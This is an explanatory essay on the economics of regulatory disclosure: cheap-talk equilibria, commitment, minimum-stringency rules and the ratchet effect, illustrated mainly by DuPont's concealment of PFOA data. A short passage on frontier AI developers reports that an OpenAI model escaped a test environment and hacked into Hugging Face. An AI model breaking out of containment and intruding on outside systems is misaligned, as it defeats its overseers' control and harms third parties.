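# How Regulators' Commitments and Rules Affect What Firms Disclose About Risk

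## What firms know, and what a regulator can promise

Regulators of hazardous industries rely heavily on what companies tell them, because the company runs the plant, pays for the tests and sees the near misses first. Economists treat this as a problem of asymmetric information, and since the early 1980s they have studied what an informed party will reveal to someone who will act on the information. Lawyers face the same problem when they draft reporting duties, penalties and amnesties. Both fields start from the idea that a firm's report depends on what the firm expects the regulator to do with it. A regulator can therefore change what firms report by changing what it promises, provided that firms believe the promise.

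### DuPont and the tap water

The American chemical company DuPont began using a compound called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia in 1951. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) reviewed thousands of internal documents to establish what the company's managers learned and when. By the end of the 1970s, the managers knew that PFOA was toxic and that it accumulated in the human body. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, told them of a study in which the fetuses of exposed rats had developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had handled the chemical while pregnant. It found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell any public authority.

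In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains near the plant, and the samples contained PFOA. Managers met that May to choose between giving up the chemical, installing equipment to destroy the emissions, and carrying on as before. Schmid's internal memo of the meeting, *C-8 Meeting Summary* (1984), recorded a consensus that the deciding issue was corporate image and liability. DuPont carried on, and the plant's emissions rose from about 37,000 pounds a year in 1984 to nearly 87,000 in 1999, according to the environmental campaign group EWG (2003).

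The US Toxic Substances Control Act already required a manufacturer to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtained information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The agency first saw the 1981 data in March 2001, when a lawyer suing DuPont mailed in copies. In its memorandum on the settlement, EPA (2013) put the theoretical maximum fine for withholding that one set of data at $183.8 million. It settled all eight counts for $10.25 million plus $6.25 million of environmental projects. DuPont admitted no guilt or liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

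DuPont's knowledge was less clear-cut than this sequence suggests. Schmid's memo also recorded a consensus that PFOA posed no health hazard at low, long-term exposure, and its attached charts listed the chemical as not causing birth defects or cancer. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out key findings. They accept that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm anyone, but they find repeated decisions not to study the chemical further. This matters for any reporting law, because requiring firms to report what they know also gives them a reason not to find out more.

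### What there is to hide

*Private risk information* is what a firm knows, and its regulator does not, about the harm its activity may cause. DuPont's managers had toxicological information about the risk before anyone outside the plant had fallen ill. They also knew of an incident, the contamination of the water supply, and had an engineering estimate of what safety would cost. An incinerator would take $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales convert to a present value of $18.8 million. Shapira and Zingales compare this with a deliberately low estimate of $369 million for the harm to the health of 70,000 neighbours. Anyone with all this information would have ordered the incinerator.

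A firm has different reasons for hiding each of these. If it admits to a high risk, it can expect a stricter rule. An incident exposes it to fines and lawsuits, and is also evidence about the underlying risk. A low cost of safety removes the best argument against a tougher standard, so a firm may hide how cheaply it could improve for fear that the regulator will demand the improvement at the next review. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Outsiders are also more likely to discover incidents, which tend to leave traces, than an engineer's cost estimate, which stays in the firm's own files. The lawsuit that exposed DuPont, for example, began with a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a company landfill.

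### Talk, evidence and promises

*Cheap talk* is a message that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, cannot be checked and binds nobody. A manager's assurance that low exposure is harmless comes close to it, at least where the manager is very unlikely to be punished if the assurance is false. People still respond to such messages, and their responses can matter a great deal, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*.

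*Verifiable disclosure* is evidence that a firm can withhold but cannot forge, such as a laboratory report or a blood sample. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the formal study of such evidence to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, and contrasts it with the cheap-talk approach, which developed at about the same time. DuPont withheld such evidence in 1997, when EPA asked for "known toxicological information" on PFOA and the company sent some but left out the human blood data from 1981.

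*Commitment* is a regulator's ability to fix in advance how it will respond to a report, and to keep to that response when it would rather not. Keeping to it is the harder part. Suppose a regulator announces that it will audit a share of all reports and fine firms that lie. If the threat works, every report is true, and the audits cost money but catch nobody. A regulator free to change its mind would cancel them, and firms that foresaw this would lie. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026) proves that firms report truthfully under this kind of audit rule when the regulator has committed to it.

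In 1991, EPA promised that chemical companies could report old risk information without facing the full penalties. Shapira and Zingales count 11,000 reports under the amnesty, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. But the terms were unclear, which made the promise a weak commitment for both sides. DuPont later argued that the terms protected it from any penalty over the tap water. The judge had great difficulty working out what EPA had agreed to, and the agency scaled back that part of its claim.

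A *uniform rule* applies the same standard to every firm, whatever each has reported about itself. For example, every plant might face the same emission ceiling. Under a *report-contingent rule*, a fine, premium or limit depends on what the firm reports, so a plant that reports a less toxic chemical might get a higher ceiling.

To predict what firms will report under either rule, economists look for an *equilibrium*, which Sobel (2007) defines formally in *Signaling Games*. In an equilibrium, the firm's report is its best choice given how the regulator responds, the regulator's response is its best choice given what it believes about the firm, and those beliefs match how firms actually behave. For example, if only dangerous firms stay silent, the regulator must believe that a silent firm is dangerous.

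### Why the word "safe" can carry no information

In the simplest case, half of all firms are safe and half are dangerous. Each firm privately knows which it is, and this private information is called its *type*. The regulator can impose a light rule, which costs a firm of either type 1, or a strict rule, which costs it 3. The public loses 10 if a dangerous firm gets the light rule. It loses 2 if a safe firm gets the strict rule, because a useful product then arrives late or not at all. When the rule matches the firm, the public loses nothing.

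Suppose the regulator takes firms at their word. A dangerous firm then loses 1 if it says "safe" and 3 if it says "dangerous", so it says "safe". Safe firms say "safe" too, so the regulator still faces an even chance that any given firm is dangerous. The public would lose 5 on average under a light rule for all and 1 under a strict rule for all, so a sensible regulator is strict with everyone. Changing the vocabulary does not help, because both types will use whichever word earns the light rule. Sobel calls an outcome in which all types send the same message a pooling equilibrium.

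Safe firms lose here. They pay 3 when they should pay 1, and telling the regulator they are safe doesn't help, because a dangerous firm could say the same. If fewer than one firm in six is dangerous, the light rule has the lower expected cost, and the dangerous firms benefit from the regulator's ignorance instead.

Farrell and Rabin make the same point with a job applicant who wants the better-paid post whether or not she can do the work. They attribute the problem to a missing correlation between what she wants the employer to believe and what is true. They also note that talk can fail without any such conflict. A speaker may as well babble to a listener who ignores everything, and the listener is right to ignore babble. This *babbling equilibrium* always exists, though Farrell and Rabin think it absurd where two parties share a language and have no reason to deceive each other.

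### A model with partial conflict

Few firms want the laxest rule at every level of risk, because some harms also hurt the firm. An explosion can kill its staff, and a poisoned customer can sue. DuPont was quick to protect its employees from PFOA but slow to protect people living nearby, which suggests that how cautious a firm wants to be depends on how much of the harm it will bear.

The standard way to represent such partial conflict comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the version used from here on, the *common model*, a firm's risk is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The firm knows θ and the regulator does not. The regulator chooses a *stringency* y, meaning how strictly it restricts the firm. The two sides' losses are

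- regulator: (y − θ)²
- firm: (y − θ + b)²

The regulator's loss is zero when y = θ, so it wants strictness to match risk exactly. The firm's loss is zero when y = θ − b. Because the losses are squared, a miss in either direction raises the loss, and doubling the miss quadruples it.

The firm's *bias*, b, is how much laxer a rule the firm wants than the regulator does at the same level of risk. If θ is 0.6 and b is 0.1, the regulator wants a stringency of 0.6 and the firm wants 0.5. The firm loses 0.01 under the regulator's ideal rule and 0.09 under a rule of 0.2, so it prefers the regulator's ideal to a rule that is far too lax. Riskier firms here want stricter rules, a correlation that was missing from the two-type case. When b is zero, the firm and the regulator want the same rule, so the firm has no reason to mislead.

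In practice, b reflects the share of the harm that a firm expects to escape paying for. Shapira and Zingales put the legal sanctions DuPont eventually paid at about $100 million in 1984 money, well below even their low estimate of the harm, and the company could hope never to pay them. The model assumes that the regulator knows b and that b is the same at every level of risk, so a richer model is needed for a firm that hides its safety costs or an incident.

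The order of moves depends on whether the regulator can commit. Without commitment, the firm learns θ and sends a report, which is cheap talk. The regulator then revises its beliefs about θ and picks the y that looks best. With commitment, the regulator first publishes a schedule that fixes y for each possible report. The firm learns θ, checks the schedule and reports. The regulator then applies the schedule, even if the report has made a different y more attractive. Crawford and Sobel analysed only the game without commitment, and showed that the firm reveals at most a rough range for its risk. The game with commitment belongs to a separate literature on delegation, in which a regulator can do better by setting a floor and letting the firm choose above it.

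### Frontier AI developers

Governments now face this problem with a new kind of firm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Lawmakers need a test they can apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and they have chosen *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Anderljung and colleagues regard compute as only a first filter, because better data or algorithms can produce an equally capable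 model with less compute.

A *compute limit* caps the computing power a developer may use to train or run models. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), California's advisers proposed a related restriction in November 2026 that would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

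Developers hold a good deal of private information. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists their datasets, model architectures, weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and training procedures, much of it protected as trade secrets. Developers also learn of incidents first. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Advocates of tighter regulation want a lower reporting threshold to cover more such incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Unlike the firm in the common model, a developer may not know its own θ, because dangerous capabilities can appear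 unexpectedly.

### The competing views

Some think the regulator should keep its discretion and listen, because firms whose interests are close enough to the public's will reveal something useful. Others would bind the regulator in advance, because firms hold back when they fear what it will do with an honest answer. A third group prefers one standard for all firms, which leaves them nothing to gain by distorting their reports. Economists who trust incentives more than restraint would attach fines, premiums or capacity limits to reports, set so that each firm does best by telling the truth. A fifth view is that regulators should check evidence instead of asking for assurances.

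The choice between them depends partly on disputed facts. Shapira and Zingales argue that heavier penalties may increase a firm's incentive to suppress what it knows. EPA drew the opposite lesson from the DuPont case and reported a significant increase in risk information from industry after it filed its complaint in 2004. But it gave no figures, and it was defending a settlement worth a small fraction of the maximum fine.

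## Listening first and deciding afterwards

The main argument for letting a regulator keep its discretion is that information cannot hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. In the common model, the regulator's best response to a report is the average risk of the firms that send it. Its expected loss is then the variance of risk among those firms, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Sorting firms by what they report can lower this variance but never raise it. A regulator that fixed one standard before hearing from any firm would have to apply it even to a plant it later learned was harmless.

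Policy writers often defend this approach as good for innovation. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) warns that prescriptive rules for digital markets can lock in existing technologies, and recommends broad principles, guidance and dialogue with firms. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also favour deciding late. Under their policy, the regulator either releases a new algorithm at once or first tests it in a sandbox, a contained trial. After a trial, it releases or withdraws the algorithm based on the results. They find that this policy reaches the social optimum but a tax on harm does not, partly because the regulator cannot observe how risky developers expect their products to be. However, their regulator learns from a test, while one that only listens depends on what firms choose to say.

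### What a biased firm can convey

Suppose b = 0.05 in the common model, so that a firm with a risk of 0.6 wants a stringency of 0.55. If the regulator believed every report, this firm would report 0.55. All the other firms would also understate their risk by 0.05, and a regulator that noticed would add 0.05 back. Firms would then understate their risk by 0.10, and so on. Exact reporting breaks down because it lets a firm lower the stringency by just the small amount it wants.

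Firms can still credibly report their risk in vaguer terms. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the firm divides the scale of possible risks into ranges and reveals only which range its own risk falls in. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, by Kono and Kandori (2021), identifies errors in the original proof and gives a correct proof of the theorem.) A firm that would like to understate its risk slightly cannot do so, because if it reported the next range down, the regulator would set a much laxer rule, often laxer than the firm itself wants.

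The ranges follow from two conditions. Call the cut-offs t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1, where N is the number of ranges. A regulator that hears "between t₁ and t₂" considers every risk in that range equally likely, so it sets the stringency at the midpoint. And a firm exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring responses, since otherwise firms just to one side of it would switch their report. The firm at tᵢ wants tᵢ − b, and it dislikes misses in either direction equally, so tᵢ − b must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

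tᵢ − b = ½ [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) − 4b

Each range is therefore 4b narrower than the one below it. The widths of the N ranges must add up to 1, so the lowest range is 1/N + 2(N − 1)b wide and the highest is 1/N − 2(N − 1)b wide. The highest range has a positive width only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, which limits the number of ranges.

With b = 0.05, the expression equals 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so three is the most the firm can convey.

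| Report | Risks it covers | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| Middle | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.700 |
| High | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

The firm with a risk of 0.533 wants a stringency of 0.483, which is 0.217 from both the low and the middle response. A firm with slightly more risk prefers the middle response, so it has no reason to claim that its risk is low.

Claims of low risk are the vaguest. More than half of all firms make the lowest claim, and fewer than one in seven make the highest. Every firm is tempted to understate its risk, so the regulator can trust a low claim only if it leads to a rule laxer than firms just above the cut-off would want. For the rule to be that lax, the claim must cover a wide range of risk, with a midpoint far below those firms. No firm is tempted to overstate its risk, so a claim of high risk can be fairly precise.

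Within a range of width w, the regulator's average squared error is w²/12, and a share w of firms falls in that range. Adding w³/12 over the three ranges gives an expected loss of 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 when the regulator learns nothing. Cheap talk therefore removes about four-fifths of the loss, but a regulator that can commit in advance could do better.

Firms gain as well. Before a firm learns its own risk, its expected loss is the regulator's loss plus b², so it falls from 0.0858 to 0.0184. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges before the firm learns its risk. If the regulator could know the exact risk, firms' expected loss would fall further, to 0.0025. But once a firm knows its risk, it wants to misstate it slightly, and the regulator knows this.

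How much talk conveys depends heavily on the bias:

| Bias b | Most ranges possible | Top of the lowest range | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.533 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.700 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0833 |

At b = 0.25, the upper of the two ranges has shrunk to nothing, and the firm can convey no information. The firm and the regulator still agree that riskier firms should face stricter rules, but this is no longer enough to make any report believable. DuPont, which could hope to avoid paying for most of the harm to its neighbours, may well have been past this point.

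These figures are for the best equilibrium at each level of bias. At b = 0.05 there is also an equilibrium with two ranges and a loss of 0.0233, as well as the babbling equilibrium. The theory does not guarantee that a firm and its regulator will reach the equilibrium with three ranges.

Laboratory results are more encouraging. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) summarises earlier experiments in which one informed person advised another. The advisers revealed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they told the truth more often than even the best equilibrium allows. The people they advised were also too trusting. These results help the case for discretion, though a company whose lawyers draft its filings would probably be less candid than a volunteer in an experiment.

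The limit on talk also depends on the two sides meeting only once and exchanging no money. *Relational Communication* (Kolotilin and Li, 2020) finds that full revelation is always possible when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly and can make voluntary payments. A firm would pay the regulator more for each step towards a laxer rule, and only a firm whose risk really was low would find the step worth the price. But paying a regulator for a favourable decision is normally bribery. Kolotilin and Li give the example of political donations, and note that such bargains stay implicit because they are illegal.

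### Asking several firms

A regulator that doubts one firm could ask its competitors. Callander and Li (2024) argue in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* that this can backfire, because competition changes what each firm wants the regulator to believe.

In their model, a regulator decides whether to approve a new technology. Each firm has its own version, whose quality is drawn at random. The firms know the quality of every version, but the regulator knows only the probabilities. If the regulator approves, the firm with the best version takes the whole market and earns a profit equal to that version's quality, while the others earn nothing. If the regulator refuses, the existing product stays on sale and its maker, the incumbent, keeps its current profit. The regulator wants high quality and does not care who supplies it, but it suffers an extra penalty if the winning version's quality falls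 below a threshold for harm. Each firm recommends a decision or stays silent. The recommendations are cheap talk, no money changes hands, and the regulator promises nothing in advance.

The regulator can believe the incumbent because the incumbent could lose its earnings from the existing product. The incumbent recommends approval only if its own version would win the market and earn more than the existing product does. Any innovation that meets both conditions is also better for the regulator. An entrant earns nothing if the regulator refuses, so it recommends approval whenever its version would win, even if the product is harmful. The regulator can therefore infer from an entrant's recommendation that the entrant has the best version, but not whether that version is good.

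The incumbent's advice is safe to follow but incomplete, because it never recommends a good innovation that would hand the market to someone else. This matters most when the regulator would refuse without further information, as it always does if it cares above all about avoiding harm. Approval then requires the incumbent to hold the best version, which happens one time in n when there are n firms. If F is the chance that a single version fails to beat the existing product, the chance of approval is (1 − Fⁿ)/n. With F at one half, the figures are:

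| Firms | Chance that some version beats the existing product | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10.0% |

With ten firms, a worthwhile innovation almost certainly exists, but the regulator blocks nine out of ten such innovations. Callander and Li show that such a regulator would do best to give the incumbent a monopoly, because a firm with no rival to fear tells the regulator everything it needs to know. To an outsider this would look like regulatory capture, even though the regulator is acting on its own preferences.

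With enough firms, a regulator that is less averse to harm approves by default, because the best of many versions is probably good. It then learns from the entrants only when none of them asks for approval. In that case the incumbent must hold the best version, and if the incumbent still argues for refusal, that version must be worse than the existing product, so the regulator refuses. But when an entrant holds the best version and it is harmful, the entrant asks for approval and gets it. With more firms, a given harmful innovation is more likely to be approved this way, although the best version is less likely to be harmful in the first place.

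Callander and Li's main historical example is FM radio. In the 1930s the incumbent broadcaster, RCA, told the US Federal Communications Commission that FM signals would interfere with AM radio and with television. The commission imposed restrictions that held FM back for more than a decade, and RCA profited as a result. The case fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that RCA had captured its regulator, so it is not evidence for one mechanism over the other.

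### Three ways to get the incumbent to speak

Callander and Li's first remedy is a temporary monopoly, in which the regulator approves the innovation but keeps entrants out for a fixed number of years. An incumbent that expects to lose the market afterwards compares a few years of higher profit with its present profit forever. If it values next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's, it recommends approval when its new profit times (1 − δ^τ) exceeds its present profit, where τ is the number of protected years. With δ = 0.9, five years of protection are enough only if the innovation would multiply its profit by more than 2.44. With ten years the figure falls to 1.54, and with twenty to 1.14. Longer protection leads incumbents to reveal more information but delays the entrants' better products, so the best length is positive and finite.

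This works like a patent, except that the protection goes to a firm that may have lost the race to innovate. The regulator must also promise to keep the protection in place, because once the incumbent has disclosed what it knows, the regulator would gain by letting the entrants in at once, and an incumbent that expected this would keep quiet. Callander and Li assume that the protection lasts its full term, so the remedy restores some of the commitment that their basic model leaves out.

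Another option is to open the existing market to entrants before deciding on the new technology. The firm that wins that market has a profit to protect and becomes the one the regulator can believe. Competition improves the existing product, but the innovation then has to beat a better product, so the winner is less likely to recommend it. Callander and Li find that the regulator should admit as many firms as possible if the best maker of the old product is also likely to be the best maker of the new one. It should keep a single firm if success with the old product is a poor predictor of success with the new one and the potential improvement from the innovation is large.

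The last remedy is to allow takeovers. The incumbent buys the entrant with the best version and recommends approval whenever that version beats the existing product, so good innovations reach the market and bad ones do not. The weakness is that the incumbent pays nothing for the entrant in the model, because an entrant that cannot persuade the regulator has nothing to sell elsewhere. Callander and Li acknowledge that entrants who foresaw this would have no reason to innovate, and that entrants would need more bargaining power for takeovers to work well.

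### Does competition really silence firms?

The result depends on which equilibrium the firms play. Callander and Li assume that a firm lobbies for whatever earns it the most and stays silent when it has nothing to gain. They acknowledge another equilibrium, in which every firm recommends what is best for society. With three or more firms, the regulator can follow the majority, so one firm can't change the decision by lying. In that equilibrium, the regulator learns the whole truth and more competition is better.

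They set this equilibrium aside because it needs firms to lobby without benefiting themselves. With an incumbent, a winning entrant and a losing entrant, whether the regulator learns the truth can depend on the losing entrant, which earns nothing whatever the regulator decides. It is reasonable to guess that such a firm would stay silent if lobbying is voluntary, but less reasonable where the law obliges every firm to answer, since the firm loses nothing by answering honestly. But it would also lie in return for a small favour. And where all the firms want a laxer rule, as in the common model, they could agree to understate the risk together, which would mislead a regulator that trusts the majority.

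With only two firms there is no majority, and the regulator cannot tell which of them has lied. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* proves that when preferences are opposed, neither one nor two fully informed spokespersons will always answer a yes-or-no question truthfully. If they did, the regulator would have no reason to pay for other sources of information. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, studied two opposed senders who lose something by lying, which should make honesty easier. He found equilibria in which the decision-maker learns the truth, but they depend on beliefs that jump after a small change in a report, and he rejects them as implausible.

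A regulator can still make better decisions after hearing from two opposed firms than from one. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, analyse a decision-maker who must choose between two actions after hearing from one or two biased senders. Suppose a product's net benefit to the public is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Its developer wants approval if the benefit is above −0.6, and a rival wants refusal if it is below 0.4. If the regulator hears only the developer, it follows the advice, because the products the developer recommends have an average benefit of 0.2. The public gains 0.16 per product on average, compared with 0.25 if the regulator knew each product's benefit. If the regulator also hears the rival, it learns that the benefit is between −0.6 and 0.4 whenever the two firms disagree. Products in that range have an average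 benefit of −0.1, so the regulator refuses them, and the public's average gain rises to 0.21.

A more extreme rival is less useful. If the rival opposed everything below 0.8, the average benefit in cases of disagreement would be 0.1, and the regulator would approve whenever the developer asked, just as if the rival had said nothing. Callander and Li's firms are more extreme still. Once an entrant holds the best version, it wants approval at every level of quality and the incumbent wants refusal at every level, so the regulator learns nothing about quality from their disagreement. The winner-take-all market therefore does more than the number of firms to silence firms in their model. Callander and Li note that if several firms profited from the existing product, more of them would be credible, though each would speak only for its own share of the market.

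Sanesi and Vaccari do not claim that competition helps in every equilibrium. With cheap talk, a regulator can always listen to one firm and ignore the other, and it then learns no more than it would from asking one firm alone.

Vespa and Wilson tested whether people can learn the truth from two biased experts. Both experts knew the right answer to a question with two parts, and the decision-maker had to find it among 129,600 equally likely possibilities. In one version, each expert was biased on one part and shared the decision-maker's aim on the other. Just under a quarter of the decisions were exactly right, and many more were close. In another version, each expert had a stake in both parts. Decision-makers could still have learned the full truth in theory, but they no longer did. They treated the two parts as separate problems and ignored what they could have learned about one from a disagreement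 on the other. A regulator could make its task easier by asking each firm about the matters in which that firm has least at stake.

All these results, except those from the general survey of one-adviser experiments, involve senders who know the same facts. Real competitors often each know only some of the facts. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl study senders who each hold a different piece of information, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. They find that cheap talk to a single decision-maker then conveys no information, although talk to several decision-makers can convey all of it. Callander and Li argue that in their own model, if each firm knows its own quality precisely and its rivals' only roughly, the regulator can still trust the incumbent, but the incumbent will recommend approval less often because it is less sure of winning.

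## Binding the regulator before firms report

In the common model, a firm understates its risk because an honest report would lead the regulator to set a stricter rule than the firm wants. The firm still has this motive when the regulator also asks its competitors. The regulator can remove the motive by giving up the power to impose that stricter rule before any firm reports. The argument for commitment is that the regulator then learns more, and that the added information is worth more than the flexibility it gave up.

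### A minimum that firms can exceed

The simplest binding promise is to let each firm set its own stringency. A firm with risk θ then picks θ − b, so the regulator's error is b for every firm and its expected loss is b². At b = 0.05 the loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.0159 in the best equilibrium with talk alone. Regulation is slightly too lax for every firm, but a constant error of 0.05 leads to a smaller expected loss than vague reports, which leave the regulator wrong by as much as 0.27.

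The regulator can improve on this by setting a minimum stringency, f. Firms with risks below f + b would like a rule laxer than f, so the rule for all of them is f. Raising f slightly brings the rule closer to the right level for firms in this group with risks above f, and moves it further away for the rest. The two effects balance when f equals the group's average risk, (f + b)/2, so the best minimum is b.

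At b = 0.05, firms with risks up to 0.1 get a stringency of 0.05. Every riskier firm chooses the rule it likes best, and its choice reveals its risk exactly. A firm that chooses 0.30, for example, must have a risk of 0.35. The regulator's squared error is b² for these firms and averages b²/3 for the firms at the minimum, so its expected loss is

(1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − (4/3)b³

which comes to 0.0023. Firms gain too. Their expected loss falls from 0.0184 to 0.0003, because only the firms at the minimum fail to get the rule they want.

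*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proved that no other binding rule does better for the regulator in this model, even among rules that involve chance, which earlier work had not considered. (In the paper, the informed party wants a higher decision than the decision-maker does, so the best rule is a maximum of 1 − b, the mirror image of the minimum here.) Using chance, a regulator could tighten the rule slightly for the riskiest firms and deter them from switching to a laxer one by making the laxer one's outcome uncertain, since firms with squared losses dislike uncertainty. But the regulator dislikes it too, and at b = 0.05 it loses at least ten times as much from the uncertainty as it gains from the tighter average.

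Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study such rules more generally. Their decision-maker commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the informed party picks one. The best set is an unbroken range if the two sides' preferences are close enough. In the common model, the range that firms use shrinks as the bias b grows. At b = 0.5 the range disappears, and the regulator's best option is to impose a stringency of 0.5 on every firm.

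### The temptation to tighten

Once a firm has chosen 0.30, the regulator knows that its risk is 0.35 and would like to raise the stringency to 0.35. If it did this to every firm above the minimum, its loss would fall from 0.0023 to about 0.0001. (It has no wish to change the rule for firms at the minimum, because their average risk is already equal to it.)

A firm that foresees the change will choose 0.25, hoping to end up at 0.30, and the escalation familiar from cheap talk begins again, leading back to vague ranges and a loss of 0.0159. Breaking the promise reduces the regulator's loss by a little over 0.002 once, but losing firms' trust increases it by 0.0136 in every later round. If new firms arrive each year and would never trust a regulator that had broken its word, the regulator does better to keep its promise as long as it gives next year at least a seventh of the weight it gives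 this year. An official who expects to leave before next year does not have this reason to keep the promise.

The same problem is starker for public utilities, because a company that has built a power station cannot move it, and the regulator can then cut prices until they cover little more than fuel and wages. Blackman and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, show that even a regulator loyal only to consumers gains from being able to commit to a fair return, because otherwise the company will not build. They argue that regulators have historically kept their promises mainly because they needed further investment, although by 1987 state commissions had disallowed an estimated $2–3 billion of spending on nuclear plants. They therefore favour technologies that require small, repeated investments, which give the regulator a reason to keep its promises each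 time.

### The ratchet effect over two periods

When a firm deals with the same regulator every year, what it reveals in one year can be used against it in the next. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models this with a central planner and a factory that interact over two periods. Only the factory knows how productive it is. In each period the planner sets a bonus per unit of output and a fixed payment or fee, and the factory decides how much to make. The planner cannot promise in the first period what it will offer in the second.

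Suppose that making y units costs y²/2 at an unproductive factory and y²/4 at a productive one, and that each unit is worth 1 to the planner after allowing for the cost of raising public money. The planner pays a bonus of 1 per unit and charges a fee of 0.5. An unproductive factory makes one unit and just breaks even. A productive factory earns its highest profit, 0.5, by making two units. If it makes only one unit to look unproductive, it earns 0.25.

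In the second period, the planner raises the fee to 1 for any factory it knows to be productive, taking the factory's whole profit. A productive factory that hid its productivity keeps the old terms and earns another 0.5. Hiding therefore costs 0.25 now and earns 0.5 later, so it is worthwhile if the factory values a unit of profit next period at more than half a unit now. A chemical plant that could cut its emissions cheaply faces the same choice.

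If every productive factory hides, low output no longer convinces the planner that a factory is unproductive, and the planner then offers terms that leave a productive factory less profit. Freixas and colleagues show that all productive factories hide when hiding costs little enough relative to the later gain, all reveal themselves when it costs enough, and each hides with some probability in between. The planner can raise the cost of hiding by raising the first bonus. In the example, hiding costs a quarter of the square of the bonus. If factories value next period's profit at 0.9 of this period's, the planner must pay at least 1.34 for output worth 1 before every productive factory will reveal itself.

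When efficiency varies continuously across firms, even a generous first contract cannot get every firm to reveal how efficient it is. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, prove this for a regulator that observes a firm's costs but cannot tell whether they reflect its efficiency or its effort. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses very little today, because a small departure from its best choice hardly affects its profit, and it gains later from an easier second contract. Halving the pretence cuts the loss to about a quarter but the gain only to a half, so a small enough pretence is always profitable. Offering extra money for admitting to high efficiency would not solve the problem, because slightly less efficient firms would claim the money and quit before the demanding second contract began. Laffont and Tirole also find that when firms differ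 little in efficiency, the best first contract leaves much of the difference hidden.

A regulator that could bind itself for both periods would offer the same contract twice and ignore what it learned in between. Laffont and Tirole prove this by treating a plan with two different contracts as a lottery between them and showing that a single contract with the average cost and payment does better. They doubt that regulators can usually make such a commitment, because one administration cannot bind the next and nobody can list every contingency in a contract. The ratchet effect is weaker where one standard covers many firms, because a firm's future rule is then not determined by its results alone.

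### Getting at the truth under a weak promise

Economists who design binding rules rely on the *revelation principle*. Under this principle, a committed regulator can achieve any outcome of a more elaborate procedure by asking each firm for its type and making it in the firm's interest to answer truthfully. Under the minimum rule, for example, the regulator can ask for θ and promise to set stringency 0.05 below the reported figure, but never below 0.05. A firm then has no reason to misreport, because the rule already gives it the concession it would have lied to get.

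The revelation principle breaks down if the regulator cannot keep to the schedule, because a truthful answer then gives it information it will use against the firm. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed that part of the principle still holds. The regulator can still ask firms for their type and make the truth one of their best answers, but firms may tell the truth only some of the time. The regulator then never becomes certain enough to exploit what it hears.

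*Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) gives an example in which even the number of possible answers matters. In the terms of the common model, half of all firms have a risk of 0.25, half have a risk of 0.75, and the bias is one sixth. The regulator can commit to paying for answers but not to how it will use the answers. It pays 0.167 for "high", 0.146 for "unsure" and nothing for "low". High-risk firms split their answers equally between "high" and "unsure", and low-risk firms split theirs equally between "unsure" and "low". The regulator responds to "high", "unsure" and "low" with stringencies of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Each firm is then indifferent between its two answers and has no reason to change what it does. A form with only two possible answers, one for each type of firm, could not produce this outcome.

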